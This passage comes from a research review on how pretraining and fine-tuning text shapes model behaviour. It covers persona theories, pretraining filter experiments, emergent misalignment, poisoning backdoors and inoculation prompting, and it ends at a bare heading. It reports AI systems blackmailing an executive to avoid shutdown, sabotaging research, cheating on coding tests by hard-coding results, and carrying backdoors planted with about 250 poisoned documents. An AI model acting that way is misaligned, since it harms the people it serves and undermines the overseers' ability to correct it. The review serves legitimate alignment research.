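Examples based on matching pages produced more misalignment than examples based on random ones, so the content of the pages mattered. But the human text mostly made the models incoherent, even though it came from the pages that activated the harmful features most. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character from pretraining to the role of assistant rather than creating a new one. A reply to a user's question written in the spirit of a villain puts the villain in that role, which a blog post about a villain doesn't do.

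This fits the formula well, but the machine-written examples differed from the human text in format as well as in being written by a language model, and either difference could explain the result. The incoherence is also a problem, because a model that answers in fragments of web pages has little opportunity to be coherently malicious. The developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data, so it isn't publicly known whether the models had been trained on those pages.

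### How much the characters explain

The model might have goals of its own, separate from those of the characters it plays. A popular cartoon shows the language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, holding up a friendly mask. On this view, the model plays the assistant only as long as that serves its own goals. At the other extreme, which Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system, the model has no goals and only runs the assistant. If the shoggoth view is right, we can learn little about the real danger from text about villains, because whatever is playing the assistant needn't resemble anyone in the training data.

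Marks and colleagues report evidence for and against the view that a language model is purely a predictor of text. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming notebook, as a base model might. A hidden agent with firm goals would presumably be less easily distracted. Another experiment is hard to reconcile with a pure predictor. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water supply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the user's sentence. In its completions, the coin landed on the side for the harmless problem 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the model consistently favored the tasks it preferred as an assistant, while its base model usually gave each outcome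 a probability of about 50%. The assistant's preferences had affected text that the assistant wasn't writing. Marks and colleagues think that several views can explain this, including one in which the assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

They also describe an intermediate possibility. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. In the second case, the system as a whole would deceive users without playing a dishonest character, so counting lies in the training text would not help predict the deception.

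Another doubt is that reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from characters in text. Networks that start from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human games. A chatbot might likewise learn to cheat on tests because cheating earns reward, whether or not cheating was common in its training text. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters where it can, since developers mostly reward behavior that a helpful person might show, but they accept that this could change as post-training grows. Their impression, which is not a measurement, is that the account predicted behavior as well as before during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal. nostalgebraist (2026), in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, has the impression, also not a measurement,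 that assistants' personalities have become less coherent as models have improved.

The evidence from inside models may also be biased toward characters. Marks and colleagues suggest that representations left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than those that post-training creates, so researchers find more of them. In the GPT-4o experiment, Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data because they expected the important representations to form during pretraining. This favored features from pretraining, and the method could easily have missed an entirely new feature from later training. The study still shows that the toxic persona feature affects behavior, but it can't show how much of the behavior comes from something else.

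Critics also object that the account can explain almost any result after the fact. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so if training on such code had left a model friendly, supporters could have said that the model had learned to play a careless programmer. In the formula, suppose the villain stays at 5%, but the rest is split between a helpful character at 65% and a careless programmer at 30%, who writes bad code half the time but otherwise misbehaves only 1% of the time. The overall rate of misbehavior is still about 5%, but after the same training example it rises to only 12% instead of 58%, because the careless programmer is as good an explanation for the bad code as the villain. Supporters could therefore get either number by adding characters and choosing their weights after seeing the result.

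Supporters reply that the training examples were more suspicious than ordinary careless code, because the assistant added security holes for no apparent reason. That is plausible, but a judgment about how suspicious the code looks is more convincing if someone makes it before the experiment.

### What would count against the account

Marks and colleagues accept that behavior very unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona would be evidence against their view, but they don't count every strange mistake. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better, and either way is still writing a character. It would be different if the number were a coded message to the reader. Similarly, a chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word may just be a poor imitation of a competent assistant, but it would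 be a serious problem for their view if a chatbot used its replies to pursue a goal no character would have. A critic and a supporter could disagree about which kind of case a given behavior is.

Predicting the effects of training beforehand would be a better test. Researchers could list the plausible characters, use the base model to estimate how likely each would be to give the replies in a planned training set, and record which other behaviors they expect to become more common. If these predictions were no more accurate than guesses based on the training set's topic, the account would have little practical value, even if models do represent characters.

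To test the role of pretraining text, researchers could pretrain otherwise identical models with different amounts of text about villains and then fine-tune all of them on the same bad advice. If the weight a model gives the villain before fine-tuning matters, the models with less of this text should become less broadly malicious, provided that removing the text lowers that weight. If all the models turned out equally malicious, the toxic persona would seem much less likely to come from villains in the training text. Vetter and colleagues describe adding or filtering such documents during pretraining as the direct test of their findings, but they lacked the computing budget for it.

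## How text about AI systems affects the way models behave as AI systems

Tice and colleagues pretrained several otherwise identical models on different amounts of text about AI systems that deceive their developers or resist their control, an experiment few researchers can afford. They were testing self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from the researcher Alex Turner. The idea is that a model trained on text in which AIs behave badly may behave badly itself, because it has learned that this is what AIs do.

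The frequency thesis has its best chance here, because the characters in the text closely resemble the one that a chatbot plays.

### Four mixes of training text

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They compared four mixes:

- **Unfiltered:** the text as it was.
- **Filtered:** the same text without most of the pages about AI.
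- **Misaligned AIs added:** the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents in which AIs misbehave, at about 1% of the tokens.
- **Aligned AIs added:** the unfiltered text plus the same proportion of documents in which AIs behave well.

The filter searched for keywords and removed every page that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language models", and every page that had both a word for an intelligent machine and a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining pages, which the researchers replaced by repeating other pages. They wanted to miss as little relevant text as possible, so the filter also removed a lot of harmless text, including a news report on a university discussion of military ethics and a podcast transcript that was mostly an advertisement for a networking course.

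Each test question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions from essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and another 1,503 from a textbook. For each question in the first set, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation makes the bad choice, and about as many in which it makes the good choice. The documents imitate news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The researchers generated no documents for the textbook questions, so the answers to those questions show whether an effect extends beyond the situations in the added text.

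The researchers also tried adding the documents late, either only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens of training after that. Both variants used about 500 million tokens of added documents, compared with 5.5 billion when the documents appeared throughout. All the models then had the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by preference optimization. The table gives the share of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action.

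| Training text | Base model, main questions | Base model, held-out questions | Assistant, main questions | Assistant, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Misaligned AIs, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Misaligned AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 45% | 38% |
| Misaligned AIs, after midtraining | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
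| Aligned AIs, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Aligned AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% | 22% |
| Aligned AIs, after midtraining | 1% | 1% | 15% | 13% |

In the base models, all the changes on the main questions were in the direction expected from self-fulfilling misalignment. Removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding text about misaligned AIs throughout training raised the rate from 45% to 51%, and adding text about aligned AIs lowered it to 9%. On the held-out questions, text about misaligned AIs had no effect when it was added throughout training, but it had a large effect when it was added late.

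### Why a count of bad depictions doesn't explain the scores

The model trained throughout on added documents about aligned AIs also had all of the unfiltered model's natural text about killer robots and scheming computers. Many of the added documents described misconduct too, because they showed an AI considering a bad option before rejecting it. A count of text depicting AI misconduct would therefore be higher for this model than for the unfiltered one, yet this model made misaligned choices a fifth as often.

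Conditional frequencies offer a better explanation. The web has plenty of text about dangerous AI, but probably not much that puts an AI in a specific dilemma and describes its decision. The researchers generated fifteen million documents of that kind, good and bad, which could easily outnumber the natural examples. If so, a model trained on the good half would have learned that an AI facing such a choice usually chooses well, even if its training data also included many pages about Skynet.

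The misaligned documents were less dominant than the aligned ones, though they should have been equally so. The effects can be compared using odds, the chance of a misaligned choice divided by the chance of an aligned one. When added throughout training, the misaligned documents multiplied the base model's odds by about 1.3 on the main questions, while the aligned documents divided them by 8. When added after midtraining, the misaligned documents multiplied the odds by 3.4, while the aligned ones divided them by roughly 90. Limited room for the score to rise doesn't explain the difference, since a score of 45% can rise further than it can fall. Perhaps the aligned documents had a larger effect because they fit with much else that the model has learned about how helpful assistants talk, but the experiment doesn't test that.

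Timing mattered more than quantity for the misaligned documents. The base models that received 500 million tokens of them late in training made misaligned choices on 67% and 74% of the main questions, compared with 51% for the model that received eleven times as many tokens spread over all of training. This contradicts the third premise of the frequency thesis, that more examples of a behavior push a model more strongly toward it.

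After post-training, the assistant that had been exposed to misaligned AIs throughout was, surprisingly, less misaligned than the unfiltered one, at 27% against 35%. With a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 21% and 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes that behavior easier to target in post-training, as in the experiments with 4chan text. If they are right, this applies only to early exposure, because the two models exposed to misaligned documents late ended at 45% and 46%, well above the unfiltered assistant.

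This model's rate of misaligned choices had already fallen substantially before post-training, during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misaligned documents in its training data had not changed. The researchers could not explain the fall. Each mix had only one training run, so the final 27% could be partly due to chance.

The filtered model gives the most direct support for the frequency thesis because it tests natural text in its natural proportions. But the filter removed neutral and favorable text about AI as well as unfavorable text, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 45% to 31% came from losing depictions of misconduct. The gap also shrank to four points after post-training. When the training data included the aligned documents, filtering made little difference. It lowered the base model's score from 9% to 4%, but after post-training the model scored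 16% with filtering and 13% without.

### How far these results extend

A two-option question is a crude measure because a model that guesses scores 50%. The unfiltered base model's 45% may therefore reflect uncertainty more than any leaning toward misconduct. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, since each question appeared in both orders. The unfiltered model favored one position more than any other base model did, which could account for some of the difference between it and the filtered model.

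The added documents closely matched the main questions, and even the held-out questions had the same author, format and general subject. The researchers also tried less closely matched text, adding to midtraining about 880 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The resulting models did far worse than those given the documents about specific dilemmas. Tice and colleagues point out that most of a novel is about other characters and the plot, and that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply a lesson from a story about a river journey to a decision about its own successor.

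The models are also much less capable than current ones, and their post-training was simple. Its safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, with little about power-seeking or deception. Better ordinary training may achieve much the same result as adding documents about aligned AIs. On the main questions, the assistant version of OLMo 3 7B, a model of similar size trained without the added documents, made misaligned choices 15% of the time. The lowest rate among the models trained with those documents was 12%, from a model that combined the filtered text with aligned documents added after midtraining.

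Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about sport, which is close to the test that Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to run. All four models became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix did consistently better than the others. This suggests that AI villains in pretraining text don't supply the malicious character that such fine-tuning brings out. If they did, the filtered model should have resisted, and perhaps the one with aligned AIs should have too. Human villains were still in the filtered text, so they may be the source instead. A model's score before fine-tuning did little to predict how it would respond to bad examples.

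A larger test had mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment on a model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, another on the same amount of their misaligned documents, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems. The researchers left out safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effects.

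On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The models trained with aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored similarly on seven sets of chat tests, which covered matters such as deception and harmful advice. The model trained with aligned documents did better on a blackmail test, and the one trained with misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both scored at least as well as the model trained with neither. The three models' averages did not differ significantly on tests of agent behavior, such as impossible coding tasks that test whether a model cheats.

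OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misconduct of either kind may make the subject more salient to a model, so that it learns good behavior more readily in later training. Alternatively, the documents may make models better at detecting when they are being tested. The results from two-option questions did not carry over to more realistic tasks. The experiments were preliminary and used only one collection of documents, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

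### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has applied a similar idea to its commercial models. In 2025 it published a study of what models do when someone is about to replace them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model with access to a company's email reads that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Other companies' models did so nearly as often, including GPT-4.1 at 80%.

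In Anthropic's original study, *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals. When an ethical option was available, the models generally preferred it, and Anthropic knew of no such case among its models in real use. The 96% therefore measures propensity on a very unusual set of prompts.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behavior might have accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills might have generalized badly, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all the safety examples used to train Claude 4 were chats, while in the blackmail scenario the model operated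 an email account on its own.

In a related scenario, where a model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI it was playing had a name other than Claude, though its rate under its own name was still quite high. This fits the idea that safety training had taught the model to behave well specifically as Claude, and that under another name it relied more on its general expectations of how AIs behave. The result doesn't show where those expectations came from.

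The researchers then tried to change the expectations. They had a language model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The stories were plainly fictional and did not deal with blackmail. A base model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories, and then on ordinary conversations, misbehaved significantly less in the tests than one trained only on the conversations.

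A larger dataset had a larger effect, cutting the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. It combined many such stories with documents that discuss the constitution directly, so the drop can't be credited to the stories alone. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Many of these stories described how the AI kept its composure or decided where to set a boundary in ordinary difficult conversations.

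Fiction worked better here than it did for Tice and colleagues, and with far less text. Anthropic's models are much more capable, and its stories focused on the AI and its reasons instead of adding an AI to someone else's story. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which factor matters, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

The constitution documents also taught the models more than question-and-answer versions of the same content did. Models that answered open-ended questions about Claude's values better after this training tended to blackmail less, so they had learned more than how to recite the text. But they answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap, which Claude Opus 4.5 still shows, means that a model can know how a character is supposed to behave without fully taking on that character.

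The models trained on the constitution documents kept their advantage throughout reinforcement learning, even as all the models improved. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, while a commercial model also gets a great deal of training on code and other practical work.

### Did fiction cause the blackmail?

Anthropic explained the behavior more definitely in public than in its research. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company attributing the behavior to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model most likely learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction.

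Anthropic's experiments show that text about AIs can change how often a model resorts to blackmail. They don't show that other text about AIs caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. A small set of conversations in which Claude advises users on ethical dilemmas worked better for its size than the stories did. The researchers also reduced misconduct by adding descriptions of software tools to safety exercises that didn't require the tools. This is evidence that the safety training was too narrow, which is a large part of Anthropic's explanation, rather than that a lack of tool descriptions caused the blackmail.

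The comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the stories also doesn't separate the effect of stories about a good AI from the effect of stories about ethical decisions in general. A third model, trained on stories about conscientious people, would have helped. The distinction matters because OpenAI's model with added documents about *misaligned* AIs did no worse on the blackmail test than its model with no added documents.

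Even if the behavior came from pretraining text, that text may not have been about AI. In novels and news reports, some people facing dismissal use secrets to keep their jobs. The scenario also resembles the start of a thriller, where an affair mentioned early is likely to matter later, so a model that had never read about a rogue computer might still continue the story with blackmail. Text about the people who use AI could matter as well. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that training on descriptions of AI users changes how models trust and cooperate, and that these changes differ from those seen after training on text about misaligned AIs.

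The model might also have worked out that blackmail would serve its goal. In one example from Kutasov and colleagues, the model has instructions to serve American interests. It reasons that it can't do so once it is shut down, recognizes that using the affair could count as blackmail, and decides that the stakes justify it. A model's stated reasoning doesn't always reliably explain its actions, and a fictional AI might reason the same way. But a system trained to complete tasks could reach this conclusion from the goal and the facts in the inbox, without having read fiction.

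That possibility belongs to the second of the three explanations, bad generalization from other training. Kutasov and colleagues set that explanation aside partly because misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, but their runs trained only harmlessness. In OpenAI's runs, which included mathematics and coding, scores improved during reinforcement learning on every chat test except blackmail. The blackmail result comes from one test on one model, but it is a reason to keep the second explanation open.

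The AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, had argued before these experiments that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values. Its members had a stake in the question because critics accused them of causing the behavior they warned about. (Their scenario *AI 2027* was the source of Tice and colleagues' question about designing a successor.) They pointed out that Claude mostly acts like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be rather than like the Terminator. In their view, bad depictions of AI have an effect only when they are very prominent in the training data and later training does little to counteract them, as with the documents about reward hacking that Hu and colleagues used.

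The later evidence supports part of this. Documents placed near the end of training had the strongest effects on base models, and post-training reduced most of the differences. But removing natural text about AI also changed the base model's choices, even though no one had made that text prominent. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both think that post-training determines how a model behaves in the situations it covers. They disagree about the situations it doesn't cover, which included the blackmail scenario.

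To settle whether fiction caused the blackmail, someone would have to pretrain a capable model without stories about hostile AIs, give it the same post-training as Claude 4, and run the blackmail scenario. The closest test so far is Tice and colleagues' comparison of filtered and unfiltered assistants, at 31% and 35% respectively. Those were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the filter removed far more than fiction. If the same proportion held for blackmail, hostile AIs in the training text would explain only a small part of it.

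The press also treated this as a question of blame. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of holding the internet responsible for Claude's behavior. But a kind of text can contribute to a model's behavior without its writers being responsible for that behavior. The developer chooses the training text, and the writers of old science fiction could not have known that anyone would use their work this way.

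### Documents that explain how an AI should behave

Later work has mostly tried to add useful text about AI rather than remove harmful text. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) train a base model on documents that discuss its model spec, a developer's written account of how the model should behave and why. They then fine-tune the model on example conversations. The documents are meant to influence what the model learns from those conversations.

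In a toy experiment, the researchers wrote two specs that explained the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec based them on the belief that good things should be affordable, and the other on a fondness for American culture. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one spec, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. Because the conversations were the same, counting the behavior they demonstrated could not have predicted the difference.

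The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and encourages calm about it. They tested the trained models as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Combining the documents with fine-tuning reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on examples with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%. Training on the documents alone was also much less effective than the combination. With much more fine-tuning data, the examples with reasoning matched the combined result, so the documents may add less for a developer who can do extensive post-training.

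Explaining the reasons for rules also helped models apply them properly. Some models trained on a list of rules alone reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful acts. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases when trained on the rules alone, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they added the reasons for the rules instead.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that such effects can be fragile. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter that shares work fairly and never mentions price, and others on documents about clerks who pick the cheapest crews. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments in which both principles gave the same answer. When the principles later conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air,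 a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the charter documents, and chose the cheaper crews 92% of the time if it had been trained on the others.

The researchers then changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to clearly favor the opposite principle. The model trained on the charter documents then followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though those documents contained 190 million tokens about it. The rate for the model trained on the profit documents fell from 92% to 46%.

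Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples carried over only partly. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% without them. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. These gains shrank when the documents described the two rules in general terms instead of demonstrating them, which is further evidence that a description teaches a behavior less well than an example. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 percentage points when supervised fine-tuning followed, but by only 8 when reinforcement learning without written reasoning followed instead. When that model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

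Most of these figures come from one invented task and a single training run per condition, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. Their finding about conversation may matter more widely. The model trained on the 164 contrary examples had learned the charter as well as the model trained without them, and its chat responses endorsed the charter about as often. Someone who only talked to the two models would have had no reason to expect one of them to depart from the charter in most of its decisions.

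## When a small amount of text has a large effect

In Baines and colleagues' trading game, 164 contrary examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. Results like this are a problem for premise 3 of the frequency thesis, which holds that the push toward a behavior grows with the amount of text that shows it. How serious the problem is depends on why so little text was enough.

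### A phrase that always gets the same response

Some models have a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker could try to plant one by publishing pages that developers later collect for pretraining. Earlier studies assumed the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical number of pages.

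Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents affects a model's behavior far more than their share of the training text. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents linking a trigger phrase to gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents weren't enough to produce this behavior.

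The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

The text that planted the backdoor made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times as large, but the backdoor worked about equally well at both sizes.

In both cases, gibberish followed the trigger every time, so its conditional frequency (q in the loss formula) is 1, and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. Adding clean text doesn't change this, because clean text never contains the trigger. Ordinary text also has some contexts like this, such as the opening words of a standard software license, which are rare on the web as a whole but nearly always lead to the same next sentence.

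The number of documents still matters, since 100 were too few. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs to train on triggered examples in a certain number of separate steps. They tested this with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They varied the share of triggered examples from 0.1% to 5%, but the backdoor's success depended on how many the model had trained on. When they put many of them in the same step, the model needed more in total, as expected if the number of steps matters.

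Premise 3 therefore holds here in a limited form. More examples help until the model has learned the response, and the amount of other text makes little difference. The researchers found the same in fine-tuning when they planted a backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the backdoor's success rate when the number of examples with the trigger stayed the same.

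Counting gibberish in the pretraining text would not have revealed the first backdoor, because web text probably includes far more than 420,000 tokens of garbled pages. Measuring how often the model produces gibberish on ordinary prompts would not have revealed the backdoor either.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

A trigger limits a behavior to one context, but fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can change a model's behavior in contexts that the examples don't cover. According to Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security vulnerability. The model then misbehaved on prompts unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that, among other things, it told users to electrocute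 themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

If the fine-tuning examples averaged 300 tokens, they totaled 1.8 million tokens, about 0.00003% as many as in Olmo 3's pretraining. None of the examples recommended violence. According to the persona account, they mattered because they were evidence about what kind of character the assistant is.

The bad examples were rare only in comparison with the pretraining text, though, since every answer in the fine-tuning text was insecure. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 and found that misalignment appeared once 25% of the answers were bad in a set of health advice, but only at 75% in a set of code. Bad answers therefore had to be fairly common among the assistant's most recent training examples, even though they were a tiny fraction of all its training text.

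They also produced the effect without supplying any bad answers. In reinforcement learning, the reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded the incorrect ones. The model became more broadly misaligned as training went on, and sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. Because the model wrote its answers during training, the behavior can't be counted in a fixed training text.

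How large the effect is depends heavily on the model and the test. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining almost entirely coherent. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data and expressed each change as a share of the room for the behavior to get worse:

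change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5. The average change was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's figure may be low partly because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral also lost some of its general ability, which may account for part of its high score.

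The insecure code had a weak effect in this comparison. On the eight questions that most studies use, the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 0% of the time on average, although the broader test found an increase of 0.18 in discrimination. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and fairly lightly, so this doesn't contradict the original result for GPT-4o. But it means that 6,000 examples of insecure code don't reliably make an assistant malicious.

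Small amounts of good text can also reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%, and correct health advice worked nearly as well.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Training it on 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to undo the resulting misalignment and even to protect the model from a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Some of what looks like a change of character may therefore come from superficial features of the text.

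### The same answers to a different request

Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment that directly tests whether the amount of insecure code explains the misalignment. They kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. As Giordani (2025) explains in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, the two datasets have identical answers, and therefore the same amount of insecure code in them, but only the original dataset made models broadly misaligned.

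Giordani looked for the difference inside a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by computing each example's gradient, which determines how training on that example would change the parameters. Gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while gradients from different datasets were often unrelated or opposed. Part of the opposition may come from centering the gradients before comparing them, since subtracting an average over both datasets leaves the two groups on opposite sides of it, but centering wouldn't create two groups where there were none. Training on the same code apparently changes the model in different ways depending on what the user asked for.

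Giordani argues that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the training that made the model an assistant, rather than creating a new tendency. In one example, the misaligned model gave a sentence about killing dangerous humans roughly the same probability as the base model did, while the ordinary assistant gave it a much lower one. If Giordani is right, the small dataset only removes a restraint and the behavior comes from the much larger pretraining text, so how often the behavior appears there could still matter a great deal.

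One of Wang and colleagues' results fits this explanation poorly. They repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and fine-tuning on bad answers made it about as misaligned as the normal version, even though it had no safety training to lose. But it had been trained to be helpful, so it may still have lost some good habits.

Two groups developed the idea behind the control into a technique called inoculation prompting, and both used that name as their paper's title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, demonstrated it with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the researchers put the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it afterward, the model answered in English but still often used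 capitals. Every training answer was in Spanish, so the conditional frequency of Spanish in the fine-tuning text was 100%, but only after an instruction to speak Spanish.

The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples nearly eliminated the broad misconduct caused by training on three datasets, including the insecure code. The models still learned to write insecure code. A sentence that was similar in form but didn't mention the flaws had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction mattered. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

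Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting on four other problems, one involving toxic text. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen for being both persuasive and toxic. Adding a request for a mean or harassing reply to each training prompt usually made the finished model's replies to ordinary prompts less hostile. Four of the five requests they tried worked better than asking the finished model to behave. The toxic text was the same each time, so this result, like Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' experiment with hidden toxic sentences, is evidence that the amount of toxic text doesn't determine its effect.

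They also trained the base model on solutions to programming problems, all of which cheated by hard-coding the expected result of the visible test. Training with two of the four instructions to cheat produced a model that solved more problems honestly than the base model did, presumably because it had still learned how to format code and follow requests.

Inoculation can depend on small differences in wording. In a test of flattery, telling the model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct worked, while "respond as if" was much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instructions that most strongly bring out the bad behavior in the model before training. Across four cases, how strongly an instruction brought out the behavior correlated with its later benefit, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

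Inoculation may hide a behavior more than remove it. Tan and colleagues found that a system prompt about writing code could still bring out broad misconduct in an inoculated model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same problem with three remedies: inoculation, mixing in harmless data, and fine-tuning on good examples afterward. In each case, models could pass the usual tests but misbehave as broadly as untreated ones when the prompt had a feature associated with the bad training data. This also weakens the evidence from mixed datasets, because a model that looks safe after training on 10% bad examples may be safe only on the tested prompts.

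### Harmless examples with harmful effects

Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Unlike the insecure code, these answers contained nothing harmful, but the model still became somewhat misaligned. Answers expressing popular tastes had no such effect. The "malicious, evil assistant" instruction reduced the misalignment here too, which suggests that the model had somehow connected unusual tastes with malice.

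According to Domingues and colleagues, others have produced emergent misalignment with scatological answers. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues produced it with facts that were individually harmless but together implied a particular persona.

Someone checking the training text for misconduct would find none in any of these datasets. In the persona account, the effect depends on which characters would plausibly give such answers.

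### Advice instead of demonstrations

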